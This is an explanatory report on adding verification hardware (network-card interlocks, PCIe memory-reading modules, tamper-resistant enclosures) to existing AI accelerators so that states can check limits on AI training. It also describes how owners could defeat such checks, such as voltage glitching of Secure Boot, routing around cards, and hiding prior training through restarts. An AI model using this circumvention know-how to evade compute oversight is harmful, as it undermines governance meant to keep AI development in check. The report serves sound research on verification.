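# Interlock modules and tamper-resistant enclosures for existing AI chips

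## What it means to add verification to an AI chip already made

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, together with its memory and circuit board. There is no dependable way to prove to a distrustful outsider what the accelerators now in data centres compute. Interlock modules and tamper-resistant enclosures are proposed additions that would provide one. An interlock module is a device on the path that data must take into or out of an accelerator, where it can observe or block that data. A tamper-resistant enclosure is a physical boundary that protects the hardware inside from undetected interference. Both are retrofits, which technicians add after manufacture without changing the chip's die. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits, and nobody can alter it once it has left the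 factory.

The proposals address a problem between rival states that agree to limit AI development but cannot see what each other's chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the task as checking that chips are used for inference, which is the everyday use of an existing model, and not for large-scale training. An owner could easily lie about this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who declares 80 percent of a data centre's work as inference and 20 percent as training, but uses all of it for one training run. Inspecting a single accelerator would not show whether it was doing training or inference, because both may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. The movement of data among the chips is far more revealing.

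Inspectors could read the code and logs, but each side would then reveal its methods to a competitor. A third party that both sides trusted could inspect them and report only the verdict. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust to do this, and they propose using hardware instead. The owner of the chips (the prover) would give the checking party (the verifier) a signed statement, for instance that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations. The exact count, the code and the data would stay private.

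Existing chips matter because there are so many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They consider it an open question whether measures outside the chip can cover every accelerator that lacks built-in security. Some chips can already measure their own activity. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these counters as the cheapest route to verification and the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them and their designers intended them for debugging.

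### Where the proposal came from

The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It pairs a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that observes the accelerator and signs or enforces claims about its use. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, says nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. It also says decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware, and that convincing prototypes could be ready by the end of 2025.

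*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, followed the same month. It described a design in which a secure processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It also mentioned a proof of concept then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. ARIA then commissioned the three-part series of 2025: an overview, a report on the technical options, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

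The series is less ambitious than the original concept. Dalrymple had wanted chips that enforced an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody could justifiably trust an untried device to be flawless. Occasional inspections would therefore be needed, and these would require a register of owners and locations. The separate processor was partly a matter of convenience. In *flexHEG*, a talk given in February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) explained that the design included it because the group expected to demonstrate the idea on a current Nvidia chip, and that a future chip could carry the same function on its own die.

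### Inside an NVL72 rack

Where a retrofit could go depends on how the servers are built. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators closely enough for software to use them as one. It has gone through three generations, the GB200, the GB300 and the Vera Rubin, and Nvidia is now bringing the third into full production. The GB200 version, described in Nvidia's *Hardware*, has 18 compute trays, which are flat drawers that each hold four accelerators and two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that manage them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each accelerator's die holds the model's weights and working data.

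Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network, NVLink, links all the accelerators in the rack through nine switch trays and a copper backplane. The slower scale-out network connects the racks, and each compute tray reaches it through four network interface cards (NICs), one per accelerator. Two network processors in each compute tray, called BlueField, carry storage and management traffic. A management controller lets operators supervise the tray remotely over a separate network. Power shelves convert incoming power to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to the trays along a metal bus bar. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Liquid flowing through cold plates cools the CPUs and accelerators, and fans cool the networking and storage parts.

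| Place in the rack | Number in a GB200 rack | What a device there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Network interface cards | 72 | Observe or block traffic between racks; possibly read HBM |
| BlueField network processors | 36 | Observe storage and management traffic |
| Drive bays on the internal PCIe links | Up to 144 | Hold a plug-in module, possibly able to read HBM |
| Management controllers | 18 | Read board data such as power use |
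| NVLink switch trays | 9 | Observe or limit traffic among the 72 accelerators |
| Power shelves and bus bar | 8 shelves, 1 bar | Meter electricity |
| Cables leaving the rack | Varies with the site | Copy or fingerprint traffic with a network tap |
| Walls of a tray or rack | 18 trays, 1 rack | Seal the hardware in |

A verification device closer to the die can monitor more traffic but must work faster. For the older H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes over PCIe, the standard internal link that leads to the wider network. Of the three places, the network card is therefore where a device can most easily keep up, but a device there can't monitor what the 72 accelerators exchange over NVLink. Data can also leave a GB200 rack through its BlueField units, so a verifier would need devices at 108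 points, not just at the 72 network cards, to monitor all the traffic that leaves through the rack's network processors. The GB300 has 90 such points, according to the counts in Nvidia's *Node Configurations*.

What fits depends on small differences between tray models. Supermicro sells a GB200 tray with up to eight drive bays, and Nvidia's own configuration fills only four, so a plug-in module might fit in a free bay. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* shows the GB300 tray's network chips mounted in pairs on two small add-on boards, so a substitute would have to match the shape and connections of the whole board.

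### Four ways to modify an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne distinguish four ways to add verification to AI chips. One is integrated hardware, where the designer builds the guarantee processor into the die or the circuit board. Signals that never leave the silicon are hard to falsify, and smugglers would find it harder to divert chips before they received the processor. This approach requires the manufacturer's cooperation and does not work for existing chips. They estimate that accelerators built this way would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

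Retrofitted hardware is made on a separate production line, possibly by a different company, and needs less help from the chip's designer. That could matter for a country that is not allowed to buy the newest Nvidia chips but whose rivals want assurances about the ones it has. However, an attacker may be able to detach the added device or feed it false readings, so most retrofit designs need some physical protection around the accelerator and the device together.

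Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's built-in controllers. A firmware update could, for example, make an accelerator stop working unless it periodically received a new licence. Many chips use Secure Boot, which accepts only code that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This keeps out amateurs, as well as any third party that wants to add verification without the manufacturer. Secure Boot is also vulnerable to physical attack. Disturbing the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature can make a false one pass, unless the chip is protected against this.

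Software is the quickest way to add verification to an existing chip. It relies on confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-isolated area of the chip called a trusted execution environment. The hardware can then use a key it holds to sign a statement, called an attestation, about the device's identity and the software loaded on it. An auditor with full logs could use these signatures to check how a developer trained a model. The owner can still run other software without checks, so this method can support claims about past work but cannot prevent any use of the chip.

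The software route has advanced since Petrie and Aarne wrote. In April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing covered a single server, and the company did not claim it would resist sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia's datasheet of June 2026 describes one trusted environment covering all 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and NVLink connections in a Vera Rubin rack. Joining so many parts is still work in progress. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference held the same month, lists an Nvidia talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of processors and switches as one system. Older racks do not gain the feature, and a wider trusted environment does not show that the hardware can withstand an owner with laboratory tools.

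### Tampering, and who would attempt it

Three terms describe physical protection. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has interfered, as a broken seal does. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts immediately to interference by erasing its secret keys or disabling the chip. It therefore needs sensors to monitor the enclosure, and usually a battery to run them when the power is off. One enclosure can combine all three types of protection.

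How much protection is enough depends on the adversary. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, while an overt one breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne class both companies under domestic regulation and states under a treaty that only calls for verification as covert, since a state that openly defied such a treaty would leave nothing to verify. A covert state has to leave no trace, but it could still assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and it might plant a weakness in the device if it had a part in designing it.

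Because of that constraint, verifying past use is less demanding than enforcing future limits. Suppose an owner has 10,000 sealed accelerators and has secretly opened 100 of them. An inspector examines 300 at random and recognises a broken seal nine times in ten. Each opened unit has a 2.7 percent chance of being caught (0.03 × 0.9), so the chance that all 100 escape notice is about 6 percent (0.973^100). An imperfect seal works well here because the cheating involves many chips. If the owner has opened only ten units, the chance that all escape notice rises to 76 percent, so the same seals would be poor protection for a secret such as a model's weights, which a thief might extract from a single device.

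Enforcement has to work against an owwho no longer minds being discovered. A state that has renounced an agreement could openly put thousands of experts to work on its own chips, and the other side would learn nothing new from a broken seal. The enclosure must therefore make the accelerator useless before the attacker can disable the guarantee processor. Enforcement also makes updates harder. Updates can be voluntary for verification, because each attestation identifies the version of the rules it was made under. Imposing new rules requires the device to stop working unless it has a recent update or licence.

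The 2024 memo justified this extra burden by arguing that if a violation had catastrophic consequences, penalties afterwards might come too late. Petrie and colleagues respond with a simple game-theoretic model in which verification alone can sustain an agreement if detection is quick enough to keep a defector's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less, the parties put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10 percent or more, and they value victory at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. These conditions depend on what governments believe, and a state that valued dominance more or feared catastrophe less would need stronger restraint than a seal.

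### Criteria for judging a retrofit

Petrie and Aarne group 25 requirements for a full flexHEG under six goals: it should let developers give guarantees about past and future workloads, resist circumvention, accept properly authorised updates, contain no backdoors, place little burden on developers, and be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Deployment speed, resistance to tampering and compatibility with existing servers are the useful measures for comparing retrofits with one another and with a redesigned chip.

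The 2027 goal already looks optimistic. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a dedicated outside project would take two to four years if integration proved straightforward, which from April 2025 means 2027 at the earliest. If integration proved harder, deployment would have to wait for the accelerator designers.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current tamper-resistant enclosures, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal when evading a limit on training means altering thousands of accelerators. They propose that circumvention should cost most actors more than they gain from it.

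Compatibility depends first on cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2 percent would be tolerable in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires the device, and 20 percent with high-level political backing. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. They set no limit for electricity use, but one percent of a GB200 rack's 120 kilowatts is only about 17 watts per accelerator. The device must also add little delay to the links between chips, because the chips constantly wait for data from one another during training.

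Cooling requirements change between server generations. A single accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure has to let that heat out. A small module in a GB200 drive bay could rely on the tray's fans, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin trays have no fans and cool everything with liquid, so the same module would need a new thermal design. The new trays also have no internal cables. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026), a GB300 tray took about 100 minutes to assemble, and the redesign cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18. An added device that brought back cables, or that made technicians break and replace a seal at every visit, would add back some of that time.

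Large AI clusters need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day, and 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions were attributed to hardware problems. An enclosure that nobody may open would need enough spare accelerators to keep running through such failures. Otherwise, its owner would lose the use of everything sealed inside with the broken part.

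## An interlock in the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface card the most promising component for an outside group to modify. In their design, a guarantee processor on the card acts as an interlock. Everything an accelerator sends to or receives from the scale-out network passes through a buffer that the processor can read. The processor can record the data, encrypt it or hold it back. Developers could replace the cards already in the servers with their own, or reprogram the existing cards if their maker agreed to sign the new firmware.

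An interlock could also be a circuit on the accelerator's die, a small separate chip beside it, or part of the HBM. All of these require new silicon next to the accelerator, whereas a technician can remove and replace a network card. Modern cards already contain general-purpose processors and circuits that encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, and they can read an accelerator's HBM directly. A card is also typically simpler than a CPU, so it has fewer flaws for an attacker to find.

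### Treating the accelerator as a black box

A frontier training run needs many racks, and the racks have to exchange data through their network cards. If the enclosure leaves no other way for data to get in or out, the guarantee processor can determine how much data an accelerator sent, when, and to which other accelerators, without any information about the chip's internal design. The chip's designer therefore has to share fewer secrets, and developers could adapt the card to a new type of accelerator more quickly.

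The data also travels in a public format. Many data centres connect their servers with RoCE v2, a protocol that copies data directly between servers' memories over Ethernet. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), this traffic moves in ordinary internet packets, which standard inspection tools can often capture. For the large messages typical of training, the packet format often adds only a few percent to the volume of data.

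A card on the network can observe data flows but not arithmetic. Ten gigabytes of output could take a second or a month to compute. Any claim about the amount of computation therefore requires either a measurement from inside the accelerator or an assumption about what happens there.

Owners would also have to upgrade the interlock when their networks became faster, whereas a device that only takes measurements, such as a power meter, could stay in place longer. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor access to a buffer and control of the encryption circuits, and leave the rest of the card's work to conventional hardware. An even simpler version would only read the buffer, without encrypting anything.

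### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon already uses network cards as a security boundary. Its cloud servers run software for several customers at once, each in a virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer. Its Nitro system moves security-sensitive operations onto a card, whose hardware helps isolate the virtual machines from one another. Petrie and Aarne modelled their interlock partly on Nitro.

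Amazon also puts its own network cards in its NVL72 systems. This is good evidence that a card from another maker can work in the rack, though Nvidia might not cooperate as much with a smaller developer. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that Amazon was working on custom cards that would let it encrypt all traffic between its servers.

Nitro is weaker evidence that the approach would work between rivals. Amazon chooses the cards, installs them and controls the building, and it uses the cards to defend against other people's software. A guarantee processor has to withstand attacks by the building's owner, who could unplug the card, run a cable around it or take it apart in a laboratory. Large cloud companies have built their own systems for configuring clusters and encrypting traffic. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could probably replace these systems with a flexHEG version, but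 that it would be costly.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before a job starts, the network cards must establish which accelerators may exchange data. Each card has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key that only the card holds. Public-key encryption is slow, so the cards use it only to deliver session keys, which encrypt the working data faster.

Suppose that accelerator A will send data to B and C, and that B will send data to C. Petrie and Aarne's protocol has seven steps:

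1. The operator declares the network graph (A to B, A to C, B to C), with a unique identity number for each device.
2. The guarantee processor on each card reads the graph and lists its recipients. A's list contains B and C, and B's list contains only C.
3. Each processor obtains its recipients' public keys. It can request them from an outside governance system, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval, or find them in a table stored on the card.
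4. Each sender's processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. The processor encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends it. A sends one copy to B and another to C.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys and can check that each sender has approval. C now holds A's key and B's key.
7. The recipients load the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and the job can begin.

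A fourth accelerator secretly connected to the cable would receive only unreadable data. With the outside governance system, a regulator would have a record of every cluster before it started work, and could set limits on bandwidth, time or cluster size. The stored table keeps these configurations private and works in a data centre with no outside connection. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply the table, but for an agreement between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production of the devices could publish its own table, so that others could compare them.

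Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators that all communicate with one another, a separate key for every pair would require about 50 million keys, compared with 10,000 under this protocol. The cards would still have to deliver nearly 100 million encrypted copies of those keys at the start (10,000 × 9,999). Routing approvals through a central service would reduce this work.

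With shared keys, however, one compromised card would hold the session keys of every accelerator that sends data to it. An attacker could use them to read those accelerators' transmissions or forge new ones. To expose forgeries, senders could occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of everything they had sent so far. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The protocol would need to allow for lost packets, which would also make the hashes differ.

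Encryption would also affect network switches that add up numbers from several accelerators in transit to reduce traffic. Nvidia calls its version of this feature SHARP. A switch cannot add numbers it cannot read, so an operator that relies on the feature would also have to give each of these switches its own guarantee processor to decrypt the numbers, add them and encrypt the result.

### How much the encryption would cost

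Petrie and Aarne estimate the computation needed for encryption as a share of an H100's arithmetic capacity. They assume AES-256, a standard cipher that processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which lets the recipient detect altered data, adds about 50%, bringing the total to 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the share needed is the number of bytes per second times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10^15.

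| Data path | Bytes per second | Encryption operations per second | Share of H100 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card at 800 gigabits per second | 100 billion | 7.5 × 10^12 | 0.4% |
| PCIe | 128 billion | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 billion | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| HBM | 3,000 billion | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |

The row for the network card is calculated the same way, using the fastest cards Petrie and Aarne mention. Their PCIe calculation mistakenly prints the HBM figure of 3,000 billion bytes, but their result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 billion bytes.

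These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Fourteen rounds of four operations is actually 56, which would raise every share by about an eighth. Dedicated circuits would do the encryption, so the percentages are a rough guide to how much computing hardware, energy or board space those circuits would need, not to how much the accelerator would slow down. At the network card, the burden is well below Petrie and Aarne's 1–2 percent limit for ordinary circumstances. Encrypting everything that passes between an accelerator and its memory would be much harder to justify.

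Encryption need not add much delay either. Petrie and Aarne propose using AES-GCM, a mode in which the cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits that does not depend on the data. A circuit can prepare this stream in advance, combine it with the data in one quick step, and send the authentication code separately. The sender must never use the same starting number twice with one key, because a single repeat could let an attacker work out secret key material. Low delay also depends on good engineering. The H100's own PCIe encryption, for example, does slow communication.

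If an interlock could not encrypt everything, it could authenticate a random sample. When two cards connect, they would privately share a key and a random seed that determines which blocks of data get a real authentication code and which get a fake one that looks the same. The recipient would check only some of the real codes, so that even an attacker with a spare flexHEG device could not find out which blocks were safe to alter.

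Suppose one block in 100 has a real code and the recipient checks half of those. An attacker who alters one block has a 0.5 percent chance of being caught, while one who alters 1,000 blocks has only a 0.7 percent chance of escaping notice (0.995^1000). As with imperfect seals, sampling is poor protection against a single small act of cheating, such as forging an operation count. Petrie and Aarne would mark blocks containing such information so that the cards always authenticated them. The encryption circuits would also have to run constantly, since an attacker could otherwise learn from their activity which blocks had real codes. The main drawback is that the data itself would travel unencrypted.

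### Counting operations across many chips

With authenticated connections, the interlocks could jointly count the floating-point operations (FLOPs) that contributed to a model. A complete record of the computation would be too large to store on every device. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs ten small programs per second and that describing each one takes a kilobyte. A job on 100,000 accelerators would then add a gigabyte to the record every second. Their counting protocol instead keeps one number per accelerator.

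The operator first switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. When the power returns, each interlock creates a new session number for itself and sets its count to zero. It keeps a log with an entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, and attaches the whole log to any data it sends. The receiving interlock copies any entries that its own log lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

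The table uses three accelerators to compare this log with a simpler method, in which each device keeps a single total and adds the sender's total whenever it receives data. The exchange between A and B is an example from Petrie and Aarne.

| Event | Log on the last device to act | Total from the log | Total from the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
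| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| A and B both send results to C, which performs 400 | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 400 | 3,900 | 8,900 |

The three accelerators performed 3,900 operations in all. The simpler method counts A's 2,000 operations twice when B's result returns to A, because B's total of 3,000 already includes them. The error grows each time data goes back and forth, which happens constantly in training. With the log, C receives two counts for A: 2,000 from B's older log and 2,500 from A itself. A's count can only rise during a session, so the higher figure includes the lower one.

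The log usually overcounts, because it includes everything an accelerator did before sending data, relevant or not. An accelerator that spent a month answering users' questions would add that whole month's work to the count for the next training run it joined, unless the operator restarted it first. The log can also miss work. If 1,000 accelerators generate practice solutions and only the successful ones send anything, the count leaves out the failed attempts.

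An accelerator may also continue calculating while it sends a long message, after the log at the front has been sent. The interlock could add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeded it. Because recipients keep the highest count rather than adding counts together, these allowances would not build up into a large error.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes. A card that sends 100 gigabytes per second could transmit it in 0.3 milliseconds. The full log would add little to a transfer of several gigabytes, but it would greatly slow short messages if every one had to carry it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices in the network could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators. To avoid double counting, the groups would have to stay fixed and not overlap.

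The protocol depends on each interlock having a correct count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking it from the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or its power use. None of these sources is network traffic, and the owner might be able to falsify them. A cautious alternative would be to assume that each accelerator has run at its maximum speed since it started. The interlock would then need only a reliable clock and the chip's rated speed, but it would overstate the computation, especially for accelerators that were often idle.

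The guarantee processor could also check the calculations themselves by reading samples from HBM and repeating some of the work. For this, Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing blocks in a Blackwell accelerator, the type used in GB200 racks.

### Data from outside the cluster

The count starts again after every restart, so a developer could try to hide earlier work. The developer could save a partly trained model, restart the accelerators, and load the model again as if it were ordinary training data. The new count would then leave out the operations that produced the model.

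To prevent this, the interlock would record the hash and size of all data from outside. The developer would then have to explain the data or prove that it was old. To check an explanation, an auditor could inspect a sample of the data and confirm that humans had produced it. To prove the data's age, the developer could have an auditor confirm that it had received the same hash a certain time earlier, or could point to the hash in a public blockchain. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation or proof of age, as long as the log kept a running total.

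Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that stops each run at 10^26 operations and accepts outside data only after three months. Reaching 10^27 operations would take ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the minimum time at 30 months by counting ten restarts, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting alone would take 27 months.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days, and an unrestricted run of 10^27 would take just under four months. With the delay, the same training would take about 31 months. Buying more accelerators would not shorten this much, because nearly all of that time would be spent waiting. The accelerators could do other work in the meantime, so the rule would delay the training without reducing the developer's computing capacity.

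A much shorter delay could prevent a developer from secretly combining two clusters running at the same time. Accelerators in a single training run exchange results so often that a delay of a few seconds might seriously slow them. The interlock could impose this delay by holding outside data in its own buffer.

The allowance for unexplained data would have to be small, but it could not be zero because users' questions cannot wait three months. An allowance of one gigabyte per day would be a strong barrier to moving in a whole model. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and would take more than two years to enter. The allowance would do less to stop a developer from having one model write training examples for the next, because a single gigabyte would hold well over 100 million words of them. An auditor could catch this only by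 reliably telling the model's writing from a human's.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that the number of operations reveals little about compliance with many rules that states might adopt, such as a requirement to use only approved models or a ban on using AI for fraud. Cankaya instead proposes collecting evidence that identifies every pass through a model, using network taps that technicians could install within weeks or months. The objection is strong for rules about how people use AI, but weaker for a treaty that only limits the size of training runs, because the parties would need to know the total number of operations.

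### Traffic that never reaches the card

The main weakness of a network-card interlock is that it cannot observe NVLink traffic inside a rack. If each of the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 performs 1,000 operations and they combine the results over NVLink, the card that sends out the answer may have a record of only 1,000 of the 72,000 operations.

The simplest solution is to treat the rack as a single unit and add the work of all 72 accelerators to everything that leaves it. The secure enclosure would then have to surround the whole rack, because otherwise the owner could tamper with the NVLink connections or take data out by another route. The rack's BlueField processors would also need interlocks. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, also treats a 72-accelerator rack as one unit and puts a network device at its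 boundary.

The interlock could still detect frontier training on Nvidia racks. At 10^15 operations per second per accelerator, one NVL72 rack would need about 44 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer would have to connect many racks through their network cards. But a single rack could perform nearly 2 × 10^23 operations in a month without sending intermediate results through a card. The interlock would therefore reveal little about smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model or running it for users.

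Larger scale-up networks are a more serious problem. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that a pod of Google TPUs can connect more than 9,000 accelerators without using the scale-out network, so a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one pod. At the same assumed speed, 9,000 accelerators would perform 10^26 operations in about four months. An interlock in the network card would be a poor choice for these systems. Nvidia is also moving towards larger units. Cankaya expects one with 576 accelerators, which would need about five and a half years for the same run.

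The alternative is to put the interlock on the scale-up network. On an H100, NVLink carries nine times as much data as an 800-gigabit network card. The links in an NVL72 rack are copper, so a device has to receive the signal, convert it to digital data and send it on, whereas with optical fibre it could passively divert part of the light.

Cankaya describes two ways to do this. The manufacturer of the NVLink switches could add a circuit that copies a sample of the traffic. This would not delay the original data, but it would require a new switch chip. Alternatively, technicians could insert retimers, which are chips that clean up and retransmit a signal on a long copper link. Current retimers add a delay of about 60 nanoseconds each time data passes through, and their makers would have to provide an extra output for the verifier. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and complex, with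 at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. A retrofit is attractive because it can be deployed quickly, and both approaches would lose much of that advantage.

### Building a card that both sides can accept

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but also a single point of failure. An owner who controls the processor in the network card can falsify the logs and release the encryption keys. A verifier who controls it may be able to steal the owner's data or shut down the accelerators.

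It is difficult to prove that such a processor contains no hidden flaw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker might make tiny changes to the silicon or replace the die inside its package, and a software update could not repair either fault.

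Petrie and Aarne propose to publish the processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A card could also carry three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so the factory cannot easily tell where to place a hidden flaw. Germany already uses this approach for classified networks in its SDoT network card, whose FPGA is configured in a secure facility. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information up to secret level. That approval shows that one alliance trusts the card, but trust between rivals is harder to achieve.

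Several existing products and research designs have some of the necessary features. AMD describes its Pensando Vulcano 800 network card as fully programmable, and it runs at the 800 gigabits per second that Petrie and Aarne specify. Customers can change how the card manages traffic, but AMD designed this flexibility for performance, and it does not make the card easier for a rival state to audit. TNIC, a research card designed for security (Giantsidi, 2025), contains only a minimal set of security functions so that its designers can formally verify them, or prove mathematically that they meet their specification. A usable interlock would need to combine this simplicity with the speed of a commercial card.

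The closest thing to a working prototype in 2026 is the "FlexNIC", a programmable network card that Lucid Computing plans to install in two servers with eight H100s each. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. The card and a separate traffic-shaping device would enforce limits on network traffic and record measurements of it without storing its contents. Another device in the cluster would compare these records with power readings and a signed description of the job. The institute's security experts would try to defeat the system, using a test plan that Lucid would not review in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish failures as well as successes.

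The project is due to deliver the FlexNIC by its end, so there is no evidence yet of how well it resists attack. The tests will cover where the chips are, how they are used and which model is loaded, but not Petrie and Aarne's distributed operation count. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and making sure that technicians have installed them correctly. In GB200 racks, 100,000 accelerators would need 100,000 network cards and another 50,000 interlocks for the BlueField processors. An H100 server connects only eight accelerators over NVLink, so the tests will provide little evidence about racks in which 72 accelerators can bypass the card.

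## Modules in expansion slots and on the management board

A new network card changes the equipment that carries every training run's traffic, but two other retrofits would not affect that traffic. One is a card in a spare PCIe slot that reads an accelerator's memory directly. The other is a new version of the module operators use to manage the server. Petrie and Aarne expect peripheral parts such as the management module to need less collaboration from chip designers and data-centre operators than the network card would.

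### A card that reads accelerator memory

During training, HBM holds the model's weights and the gradients used to update them. A device that could read HBM could check whether a model has the declared architecture. It could also detect a training run that its owner had declared as inference, because ordinary inference produces no gradients.

Petrie and Aarne describe an auditing method that Shavit proposed in 2023. The guarantee processor copies the memory at random moments and stores a hash of each copy. Later, the developer gives an auditor the copies, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one copy to the next. The auditor checks the copies against the hashes, so the developer cannot swap in a different model afterwards. The auditor sees the model unless the processor does the checking.

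The accelerator needs no new silicon to communicate directly with a module in an expansion slot. Nvidia's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* describes a feature, available since its Kepler chips, that lets other companies' PCIe devices exchange data directly with an accelerator. Network cards, storage adapters and video-capture devices already use it.

Connection speed limits how much of a chip's memory a module can read. An H100's PCIe connection carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, but a drive bay usually has a quarter as many lanes, so a module in one could read about 16 gigabytes per second. It would need five seconds to copy the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. In that time the H100 could move 15 terabytes to and from that memory, so the copy would mix data from many different moments. The H100 would have to pause for each full copy, or the module would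 have to use small samples instead.

The card could withhold its signature from a certificate, which is enough for verification. It could not block anything itself, because the accelerator's data does not pass through it, so it could enforce a limit only if the accelerator's firmware required periodic licences from the card.

### Who controls the route to the memory

A memory read over PCIe goes to an address, and the prover runs the server software that maps addresses to memory. The prover could therefore send the card's requests to a region that holds a harmless workload while the real one runs elsewhere, or leave the memory inaccessible to the card and blame a configuration fault.

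Nvidia's instructions require the card and the accelerator to connect through the same root complex, the hub that joins PCIe devices to a CPU. A GB200 tray has two CPUs, so a module in one drive bay might not reach all four accelerators. Access also depends on the server's settings. For the GB300, Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells operators to open the direct routes with an operating system kernel setting.

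Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify the reads, because the reads physically pass through several components. Their research plan leaves open how to make such reads more trustworthy, and whether the checks could become harder to defeat with each operation, so that an attacker could not get past all of them with a single modification.

### Why confidential computing blocks the card

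If the accelerator encrypted and authenticated its replies, the server could not forge them. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt their PCIe traffic, but only in a mode designed to prevent outside devices from accessing the data.

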